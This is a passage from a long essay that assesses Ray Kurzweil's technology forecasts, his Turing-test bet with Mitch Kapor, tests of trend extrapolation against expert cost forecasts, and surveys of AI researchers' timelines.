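Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He grades this correct because people carry phones in their shirt pockets and pin music players to their blouses. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he grades this correct because he counts cameras, MP3 players and game players as portable computers.

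A simple test of such a reading is whether it was already true when Kurzweil made the prediction. Rennie applies it to a talk from February 2005, in which Kurzweil said computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant only that smartphones and other small devices would spread, they already had, since much of his audience carried one. Kurzweil's readings of his 1999 book fail the test too. The PalmPilot, a computer without a keyboard that fitted in a shirt pocket, went on sale in 1996, and by then Nintendo had sold tens of millions of Game Boys.

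Words like "common" cause similar trouble. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a product common once people can buy it. Kurzweil stood by his claim that three-dimensional chips were commonly used in 2009, but Rennie cites a market survey with a forecast that they would reach only about 6 percent of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015. Kurzweil also relied on apps that appeared in the second half of 2009 to support his claim that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech.

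Many of the predictions also make several claims at once. Suppose each prediction makes three claims, and each claim independently has a 70 percent chance of being right. The forecaster will score about 70 percent if judges grade the claims separately, but only about 34 percent (0.7³) if they require all three claims in a prediction to be right.

Splitting a statement into separate predictions can also unfairly raise or lower Kurzweil's score. He predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got a point for predicting that local roads would change little. But when several predictions depend on one technology, its failure counts against him several times.

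Three predictions for 2009 show how much the rule matters. The table gives Kurzweil's verdict, then applies three other rules to the same statements:

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's verdict | All parts true by the end of 2009? | Parts true | True by 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers come in many sizes and shapes, and are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | correct | no | 1 of 2 | mostly: watches and earbuds, but few rings or earrings |
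| People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by "body LANs" | essentially correct | no | 0 of 2 | no, for most people |
| A top supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion operations per second | off by a few years | no | 0 of 1 | yes, in 2012 |

Kurzweil gets full or nearly full credit for all three predictions under his own scoring rules, but no credit under the strictest rules. To reach a dozen computers per person, he counts each processor core as a separate computer and includes desktop printers.

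The supercomputer prediction is easier to score because it specifies a measurable speed. The fastest machine at the end of 2009 managed about 1.8 quadrillion operations per second, an eleventh of the 20 quadrillion Kurzweil predicted. One critic called the prediction "laughably wrong". But supercomputers were getting almost twice as fast each year, and IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of 20 quadrillion in 2012, only three years after Kurzweil's date.

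Kurzweil defends near misses with a scene from his film *The Singularity is Near*, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He says he would then lose his bet on the date, but his vision of the future would still be essentially correct, because his critics expected the event centuries later or never. This defense is reasonable for a forecast made 27 years ahead, but less so for the 2009 predictions, where being ten years late means an event took twice as long as he said.

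Whether "ten years late" counts as wrong also depends on what the forecast is for. In an argument with a scientist who says a hundred years, Kurzweil can be ten years off and still be much closer. But he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, and for that purpose ten years is far too large an error. Rennie points out that a company that entered the market in the 2000s with a product that needed self-driving cars or widespread speech translation would have been in trouble.

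### Results by field

Armstrong published the average rating of each statement about 2019. His volunteers unanimously rated five statements false, all about virtual reality: phone calls with three-dimensional images, projected people indistinguishable from real ones, convincing artificial touch, the medical and sexual uses of that touch, and a preference for such encounters even when the other person is nearby. These statements overlap so much that they reflect only one or two separate mistakes.

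The two predictions with the best ratings were about society, and neither came from an exponential curve. Volunteers were most confident that Kurzweil had been right about an underclass still existing. Next was his prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases tracked almost everything they did, which Armstrong thought was impressive for 1999.

Kurzweil's technical predictions about software did better than those about hardware or biology, according to another reader of Armstrong's results. He predicted that massively parallel neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, and they were, although few people would have predicted it in 1999 from the state of the field. He also expected speech recognition and machine translation to become everyday tools, which they did in the late 2010s. Hardware has produced some of the clearer misses, although Lanier had expected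 at Monterey that software would be the weak point of Kurzweil's forecasts.

Kurzweil predicted both how engineers would build computer hardware and how fast it would be, and both predictions for 2019 were wrong. He expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a prevalent form of circuitry by then, but chipmakers still use silicon. He also expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain, but a graphics card at about that price performed roughly 1.3 × 10¹³ calculations per second, about 1/1,500 of his figure for the brain.

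Kurzweil's predictions about everyday use were the other weak group. He had expected telemedicine to be in wide use by 2009, but the economist Arnold Kling, in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, found that it was only starting to reach the health care industry years later. The one success Kling found was the Kindle, which resembles an electronic reader Kurzweil had predicted. Doctors could have held video consultations long before most of them did, but one can't tell from a trend in computing power when insurers will pay for these consultations or when patients will prefer them.

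Kurzweil's predictions about biology did badly in both periods. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) notes that he predicted an expected lifespan of over a hundred years for 2019, while the actual American figure was 78.9. He hedged his 2009 prediction about cancer, so a judge could score it either way. He wrote that drugs which cut off a tumour's blood supply would help to reduce cancer, then had a fictional visitor from the future tell him that such treatments had eliminated most forms of it as a major killer. He answers her that he wasn't willing to predict that.

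### What has come true since 2019

Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 look much better at the end of 2026. *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019* quotes his prediction that people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities" as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. Few people did in 2019, but chatbots made such relationships common within about four years, a delay of only a fifth of the prediction's 20-year horizon. He also predicted that most of the world's computation would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms. Genetic algorithms remain a niche, but neural networks' share has probably passed half by now because chips designed for AI supply so much of the new capacity.

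Others have moved much less:

| Prediction for 2019 | In 2019 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Displays in glasses and contact lenses are the main way to use a computer | false | false |
| Nearly all roads have automated driving systems | false | false, though driverless taxis serve a number of cities |
| Electronic memory has fully replaced rotating disks | false | false, as data centres still use disks |
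| Expected lifespan exceeds 100 years | false | false, with the United States at about 79 |

The delay was longer for military drones. Kurzweil predicted that "unmanned intelligent airborne devices" would dominate warfare by 2009, and he graded this correct based on American drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Most observers would have disagreed at the time, since soldiers still did most of the fighting with rifles, artillery and roadside bombs. Drones came to dominate the front in Ukraine around 2023 to 2025, about fifteen years later than he predicted.

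A prediction can also come true only temporarily. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The pandemic made this happen in many countries for some months in 2020, and then most pupils returned to their classrooms. The technology had been good enough for years, but people preferred to meet in person.

Kurzweil's supporters sometimes say that he is wrong only about dates, and that what he predicted for 2009 arrived in 2019. He might always be ten years early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Either error would delay the 2009 predictions by ten years, because he made them ten years ahead. His 2019 predictions would come true in 2029 with a constant ten-year delay, but in 2039 at half speed. The results so far fit neither pattern well. Companion chatbots were about four years late, while his predictions about headsets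 and lifespans show little sign of coming true by either date.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to the bet's public record, *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

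The two men agreed on a much harder test than the ones that make headlines. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. That comes to 24 hours of conversation. All the candidates may invent a life story. The computer must then pass in two ways:

1. At least two of the three judges must believe that it is human.
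2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would often fail a single trial. Suppose judges recognise a real person as human two times in three. The machine would then convince at least two of the three judges with probability

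3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) + (2/3)³ ≈ 0.74.

If the judges' rankings were random, the machine would meet the second condition in 36 cases out of 64, or 56 percent. Each session has at least three trials, and the published rules don't say how to combine the results. That decision falls to a committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member they choose together, or their stand-ins. Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet even with a machine good enough to win it, if the committee held only one session and required several passes in a row.

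Kapor's main argument was that people draw on a lifetime in a human body, which a machine would have to fake. Language models have learned to fake it from the huge amount that people have written about their lives. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, first released in 2025, in which 284 participants took part in eight five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen and then decided which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a particular character, in 73 percent of its rounds and the real human in 27 percent, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026). The same article dates the study's publication in the journal PNAS to May 2026. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than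 Humans* (Bradley, 2026) gives 56 percent for another model.

The character mattered a great deal. *Who are you?* (2026) calls the effect "strongly prompt-dependent", and in an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with the best instructions convinced judges it was human in only 49.7 percent of games, against 66 percent for human participants. In the later experiment, judges' accuracy showed no consistent relationship with how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots.

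Other researchers have found similar results in text. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model took the test in Finnish, which its testers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, about the same as guessing. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 short tests on tasks that included conversation, image captions and estimating colours. Speech, which the bet does not require, was much harder to imitate. In the English tests of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system to be human 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real people.

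These results make Kurzweil the favourite, but they don't settle the bet. The bet's rules give a judge two hours, compared with five minutes in the experiment by Jones and Bergen. That is long enough to return to an earlier answer and check whether the candidate's invented life story is consistent, or to teach the candidate a new game and watch how it learns. A machine must also hide much of what it knows, because seeming too capable could give it away.

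The bet is still open. Kurzweil declined to claim an easy victory in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. He wasn't convinced, and he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). As of October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave him an 85 percent chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

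If he wins, he will have named the date 27 years in advance, or 30 counting from the 1999 book, which would be his most impressive success. A win wouldn't show that machines can do everything people can, which he also predicts for 2029, because a machine can pass as human in conversation without being able to run a laboratory or repair a boiler.

### What would a fair baseline be?

We can't judge whether 42 percent or 24 percent is a good score without knowing what someone else would have scored. Armstrong pointed out that even 30 percent is far above chance, since most specific statements about the future turn out false. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

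Chance is a weak baseline, however. By the volunteers' ratings, a sceptic who read the book in 1999 and rejected every prediction in it would have been right about 46 percent of the statements for 2009 and 67 percent of those for 2019. She would have beaten Kurzweil narrowly on the first set and by a wide margin on the second. Yet her forecasts would have been useless to anyone deciding what to build, and she would have missed the rise of neural networks. A fair score should therefore give more credit for a surprising success than for a safe one, which requires knowing how surprising each prediction was when Kurzweil made it.

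Readers of Armstrong's results suggested asking people without special knowledge which of Kurzweil's predictions they agree with, before the date arrives, and then comparing their record with his. One reader remembered marking his agreement and disagreement in the margins of the 1999 book in high school. This comparison would still undervalue Kurzweil, because thinking of a prediction is often harder than judging it, but it would be a much better test than comparing him with chance.

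Without such a record, the best comparison is with other people who made long-range predictions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of such predictions from the consultancy Arb Research. Arb collected hundreds of non-fiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and scored those whose dates had passed. With ambiguous cases and near misses left out, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 24 percent. Karnofsky concluded in 2022 that the record of futurists seemed "fine".

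If we leave out the undecided ratings in the same way, Kurzweil scores 48 percent for 2009 and 26 percent for 2019. His ten-year score is level with Clarke's, and his twenty-year score is level with Heinlein's. The comparison is rough, because Arb and Armstrong's volunteers used different rules and many of the writers' predictions were for dates further ahead than Kurzweil's. But it suggests that his record is ordinary for a well-known futurist and far below 86 percent.

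Luu's stricter method supports the same conclusion. He gave Kurzweil 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. His best performers included the programmer Steve Yegge, at 50 percent, who knew a single field deeply, and the economist Bryan Caplan, at 100 percent, who mostly bet against other people's bold claims. Caplan got his perfect score largely by choosing safe predictions, so it isn't comparable with Kurzweil's either.

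Other futurists who grade themselves get similar marks. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rated 66 percent of his 1990s forecasts correct and 22 percent essentially correct, for a total of 88 percent, close to Kurzweil's 86.

The most useful comparison may be with Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who in 1967 listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright reported how a panel of experts had rated the list. Open Philanthropy notes that the panelists disagreed widely about how many forecasts had come true. They rated the many uses of lasers among the best forecasts and human hibernation among the worst. Overall, they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications, which Albright attributed to steady long-term trends in those fields.

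## Tests of trend models against expert judgement

Albright attributed the good forecasts about computing to the field's steady trends. If he was right, a forecaster might do just as well by extending the trends without consulting experts. Researchers have since tested trend extrapolation on the costs of dozens of technologies, and in a few cases they have compared it with expert forecasts of the same costs.

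### Two rules for falling costs

Most of these tests use one of two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, is the rule that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. If y is the cost, t the time in years and x cumulative production, the two rules are:

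Moore's law: y = B e^(−gt)

Wright's law: y = B x^(−w)

A forecaster estimates the constants B, g and w from past data. Under Wright's law with w = 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent. If production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year, and Moore's law fits just as well. The two rules give different forecasts only when production growth changes. If production growth slowed to one doubling every four years, Wright's law would imply a fall of about 5 percent a year, while Moore's law would still imply 11 percent.

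Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They used hindcasts, or forecasts made from only the data available at a past date. For each past year of each technology, they fitted each rule to the earlier costs, forecast the later ones and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

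| Rule | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright with a one-year lag | cumulative production up to the previous year | close to Wright |
| Moore | time | close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | the current year's production | worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | current and cumulative production | worse at long horizons |
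| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is typical of overfitting. A formula with an extra constant can fit chance variations in the data that won't recur. Kurzweil's 2001 formula for computing also had one more constant than a plain exponential, and it may have overshot after 2005 for the same reason.

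For the other five rules, the typical error grew with the forecast horizon roughly as

√(error) = 0.17 + 0.025 × (years ahead),

where the error is in powers of ten. That makes a typical forecast wrong by about 9 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of almost 3 after twenty. A factor of 3 is a serious error for someone planning a factory, but it is small beside the changes that some of these technologies went through. The errors also varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules, so a forecaster should worry less about which rule to use than about how erratic the technology has been.

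Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve faster than others but follow the same kind of curve. Many chemicals and household appliances also became exponentially cheaper, by a few percent a year. This is some evidence against Kurzweil's later restriction of his law to information technologies.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed so similarly because production grew exponentially in almost every case. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out the consequences and tested them on 51 products. If production grows at a constant rate, the two laws have the same expected error. Wright's law can do much better only if production growth fluctuates a lot, which it rarely did. The tests also favoured Wright's law by using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

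The tie leaves open whether time or production drives costs down, which matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. Under Wright's law, a subsidy makes panels cheaper sooner by increasing production, while under Moore's law it has no effect on their cost.

Applying Wright's law also requires judgement. The forecaster has to decide whether to count production worldwide or by region, and whether to treat variants of a technology as one product or several. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines these choices for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Equally defensible choices gave materially different forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production.

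### The random walk with drift

A forecast is more useful if it comes with a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost y changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n.

The shocks accumulate. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trend line. The best forecast for h years ahead is therefore today's log cost plus h times the drift.

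Two things can make that forecast wrong. The first is the h shocks still to come. If s is the typical size of a yearly shock (its standard deviation), they contribute a variance of s²h. The second is that the forecaster has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of s²/m. Over h years any mistake in the drift multiplies by h, which adds s²h²/m. The total is

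error variance ≈ s²(h + h²/m).

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by 10 percent a year in logs, with yearly noise of 0.15, over twenty years of data. For a forecast ten years ahead:

- The median log cost falls by 10 × 0.10 = 1, so the median cost is e⁻¹, or 37 percent of today's.
- The error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.34, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.58.
- One standard deviation either side of the median runs from e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or from 21 to 66 percent of today's cost.

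The cost has about a two in three chance of ending up within that range, and about a 4 percent chance of being no lower than today's.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. After they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. With their correction, the range in the example widens to between 17 and 80 percent of today's cost, and the chance of no fall rises to about 10 percent.

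They then published a forecast for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. It gave a median of about $0.15 for 2030 and a 5 percent chance that panels would be no cheaper than in 2013. By 2024 panels sold for around $0.10 per watt on the world market, well below the median path but inside the 95 percent range.

The same arithmetic can give a range of dates. Suppose a product becomes practical once the cost in the example falls to 37 percent of today's. By the simple formula, the chance that the cost has fallen that far is 17 percent after six years, 50 percent after ten and 84 percent after nineteen. A forecaster who gives only "ten years" hides most of this uncertainty, even though the trend is real.

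Advances in computing are easier to date because the trend is strong relative to the noise. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the log cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year with noise of 0.24. The formula gives a median of 14 years for a thousandfold fall in cost, with a one-standard-deviation range of only 12 to 16 years. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's practice of timing his inventions by the price of components. It doesn't help estimate how much computing a milestone needs, which his forecasts also depend on.

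The drift is an average, and single products often improve in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million listings of electronic components to track the best performance on the market each year for 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips (*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*). They counted an improvement of more than about 26 percent as a substantial advance, and found that 78 percent of bursts of these advances lasted a single year.

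They also tried to predict the next advance for 204 capabilities. Adding information about the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers didn't make the forecasts better than those based only on the past record of the best products. More detail about the present state of a technology therefore doesn't necessarily improve a forecast, though a specialist might know something that isn't in a catalogue, such as what a laboratory is about to release.

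### Experts and models on the same energy costs

The best direct comparison uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical forecasts from experts. Researchers usually ask each expert for a median, a low value and a high value, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles for the low and high. If the experts are well calibrated, the true value falls between their 5th and 95th percentiles about 90% of the time.

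In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of energy technology costs with those of four trend models, some based on Wright's law and some on Moore's law. They gave the models only the data available at various past dates, then checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019. The comparison covered six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

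The models forecast costs better than the experts did. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and their medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods' medians were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think costs probably fell faster than forecast because the whole energy sector changed, as governments supported clean technologies and markets for them grew.

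The experts underestimated progress, as Kurzweil could point out, but so did the trend models, which aren't subject to scientist's pessimism or the intuitive linear view. At least part of the experts' error therefore came from a speed-up that was not visible in the past data. Their most distinctive fault was overconfidence, which is harder to excuse. They gave narrow ranges, and when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

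The sample is also small. The two kinds of wind power have much in common, as do the two electrolysers, so the six technologies amount to fewer than six independent tests. All the forecasts covered ten years or less, during a decade that was unusually good for clean energy. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases, and some of the experts' ranges contained the true cost. Experts may also do better on questions other than cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) favours asking them to rate a technology's complexity and using the ratings in a trend model.

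### How solar power surprised the forecasters

The largest errors were in projections for solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made them using large computer models of the economy and energy system. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and no projection reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, a total of 80 percent over ten years, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

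The teams called their results scenarios rather than forecasts, and nobody had asked a panel of experts for its best guess. Expert judgement still entered through the assumptions. Such models often include Wright's law, but modellers add limits on how fast companies can build solar plants and a "floor" below which the cost can never fall. In this case, the modellers' judgement made a good trend forecast worse. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. They also note that a 2010 forecast that used Wright's law without such additions came far closer to the 2020 cost than any scenario from that time.

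In *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the scientist Ryan Wiser recalls that he and his colleagues expected large American solar projects to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050. By 2022 projects were already being built for $1,000 per kilowatt. Wind power costs also fell much faster between 2015 and 2020 than specialists had expected. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that the specialists' forecasts in a 2020 survey were about 50 percent lower than those in a 2015 survey.

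Fear of embarrassment may be one reason experts forecast cautiously. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that prices will fall 80 percent in ten years, even though solar prices have already done so. This resembles Kurzweil's complaint that scientists are trained to speak cautiously. Gambhir also warned that prices might reach a floor, since a polysilicon shortage had pushed solar prices up in early 2021. Prices later resumed their fall, but materials do set a lower limit on a panel's cost.

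Forecasters have become less pessimistic since then, though perhaps not by enough. In *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues reviewed 40 studies published since 2020, with more than 150 scenarios, and judged the cost projections for large solar plants and lithium-ion batteries still too high. For the United States, the projected investment cost of large solar plants in 2050 was 30 percent above what such plants already cost. Those projections can't be checked until 2050, but they can be right only if large solar plants become more expensive to build.

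The projections also disagreed with one another. Worldwide, large solar plants cost an average of about $500 per kilowatt by the end of 2023, while the studies' average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630. The onshore wind projections showed less sign of pessimism, since those for 2030 lay within the range of current costs, which vary widely from place to place. A later paper, *Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025), published a database of projections from 114 studies, which will make it easier to score them as their dates arrive.

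Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Many of the forecasters worked in or with the nuclear industry, so this may be the planning fallacy on a large scale. Adjusting for the pessimism of the solar forecasts would have made these nuclear forecasts worse. Extending the past trend would have worked better than expert forecasts for both technologies, because solar costs had been falling and nuclear costs had been rising.

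### Politics, epidemics and old technology forecasts

The best-known comparison of experts with simple extrapolation is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting. Over about two decades, he collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically predicted whether something, such as a country's economic growth or defence spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock compared their forecasts with those produced by mechanical rules, including one that extends the most recent trend.

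In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported finding no domain in which the experts clearly beat even crude extrapolation rules. More sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. The experts were also overconfident. Events they had rated impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time.

Tetlock's results are strong evidence against trusting expert judgement merely because it comes from experts, but they give Kurzweil limited support. Tetlock's rules worked largely because most things in politics change slowly over a few years. The rules didn't project anything like a thousandfold improvement, and his political experts weren't scientists judging a technical obstacle in their own field.

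People sometimes forecast better than models. During the coronavirus pandemic, a group of researchers and volunteers forecast cases and deaths in Germany and Poland up to four weeks ahead. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that their combined two-week forecast scored 11 percent better than a combination of computer models for cases, but 26 percent worse for deaths. A likely reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which suits a model, while cases depend on new rules and changes in behaviour that people can read about in the news.

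Two studies examine older technology forecasts. In 2013 Shannon Fye and three colleagues compared nine characteristics of such forecasts and found that only the method and the forecast horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative methods, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Overall, forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, which contradicts any general rule that they are too pessimistic.

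Fye and her colleagues also found that expert methods had the highest share of forecast events that eventually happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of when to trust an expert's intuition. But the experts and the quantitative forecasters weren't answering the same questions. People use quantitative methods where they have a series of measurements, and questions with that kind of data may be easier to answer.

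In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, assessed forecasts of the military technology of 2020 that writers had made in the 1990s using their own judgement. They rated the forecasts' overall accuracy as quite high, even at horizons of twenty to thirty years. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as weapons and armour. Albright's panel had found a similar advantage for computing and communications. Expert judgement, like trend extrapolation, seems to work best in fields where progress is steady.

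### What the tests leave out

The databases behind the trend tests favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, so a technology abandoned after four years couldn't qualify. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. They made that choice using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had.

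Solar panels and nuclear power both reached practical use in the late 1950s. By 2013 a watt of solar capacity cost about 2,300 times less than in 1956, after inflation, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. Someone choosing between them in 1960 had almost no data for estimating either trend. Way and colleagues write that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The good results for trend extrapolation therefore apply to a select group of technologies, and a forecaster first has to know that a technology belongs to it.

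Few of the tests reach far enough ahead to check Kurzweil's longest forecasts. Farmer and Lafond stopped at twenty years because few of their records were long enough, and even within that range progress tended to be slightly slower than they forecast. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045, forty years ahead. With the noise and twenty years of data from the earlier example, the formula gives a standard deviation at forty years of about 1.6 in logs, so the one-standard-deviation range runs from a fifth of the median cost to five times it. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the drift, because the h²/m term exceeds the h term when the forecast horizon is longer than the data record.

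A longer record helps only if the drift has stayed the same. With a hundred years of data, the range narrows to a factor of three either way. But Nagy and colleagues cite research showing that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so the drift in those technologies hasn't been constant. A trend can also break when the technology changes. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), any formula for a technology's cost will probably fail when the technology changes substantially. The trend in computing per dollar continued through several such changes, but airliner speeds stopped rising.

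The main limit of the trend tests is that nearly all of them concern the cost of products already on sale. A self-replicating machine or a pill that blocks the storage of fat has no price history, so researchers can't apply Wright's law or Moore's law to it directly. CMCC points out that experts are often the only source of forecasts for new technologies. Researchers have therefore compared the two methods mainly where a trend already existed, and much less often on the kind of breakthrough Kurzweil and the Nobel laureate were arguing about.

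## Forecasts of AI by researchers and by trend

Human-level AI is a breakthrough with no price history, but people have forecast it for decades using both expert opinion and trend extrapolation. Some of the dates they predicted have passed, as have many predicted dates for narrower achievements.

### Optimists, then doubters

The first AI researchers were far more optimistic than Kurzweil. Simon expected machines to do any human work by 1985. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

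By 1972 expectations had changed. Donald Michie of Edinburgh polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, and their median estimate was that machines would reach adult human-level intelligence in fifty years, or 2022.

Doubt was most widespread at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in July 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave the field its name. The organisers polled the audience on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41 percent said in more than fifty years and another 41 percent said never. Kurzweil argued at the same conference that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years.

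This poll supports Kurzweil's complaint about experts much better than the Stanford event he usually cites. But the wording of the question made late answers more likely, because someone who expected machines to do every human job but never to feel anything could reasonably have said "never".

Respondents gave earlier dates when asked about less capable machines. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, including the most cited AI researchers, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 2040.

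### Three large surveys

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, led three much larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. She and her colleagues turned each respondent's answers into a curve of probability over time, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
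| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks barely changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but researchers probably changed their forecasts mainly because they had seen something they hadn't expected.

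The surveys also asked the same researchers about 32 separate tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, and the dates they gave for these moved earlier by only about a year on average. Their date for "everything" seems to have depended more on the general mood than on any list of obstacles.

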